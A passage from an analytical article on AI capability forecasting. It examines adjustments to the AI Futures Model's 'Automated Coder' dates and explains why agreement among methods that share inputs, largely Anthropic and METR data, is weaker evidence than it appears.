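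Lifland makes a similar allowance for training data. The model assumes that data improve at the same pace as algorithms, but companies may find it harder to produce good examples of long research projects than of short programming tasks. For this reason, and because the model may contain unknown mistakes, he expects an Automated Coder later than the model does. Halstead lowers the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. These adjustments are sensible, but they are not based on a trend, and another forecaster could reasonably make much larger ones.

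### When several methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date. He had guessed the inputs separately, before seeing the results, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The three methods are not fully independent. All of them use the AI Futures Model, with the same projections of computing power and staff and the same account of how AI speeds up research. They differ in how they decide which level of capability counts as an Automated Coder, but one person chose the values for all three. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 may for that reason find an uplift of 20, a horizon of one year and a matching level of revenue equally plausible. The group acknowledges that it may have favoured its existing views without noticing, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift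 model before choosing his uplift inputs.

Agreement between forecasting methods is much weaker evidence when the methods share errors. If three methods each have a typical error of two years, averaging them reduces that error to about 1.2 years when their errors are independent, but only to about 1.9 years when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, the second and third methods add almost no accuracy.

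The November methods have even more in common, because most of them depend on Anthropic's staff surveys, its record of automated tasks or METR's estimate of its acceleration, all of which describe one company during one unusually fast year. If Anthropic's models improved quickly because of a few discoveries that it cannot repeat, most of the dates in 2027 are too early for the same reason. If its staff and METR have measured the start of a lasting feedback loop, those dates could be too late, because most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration.
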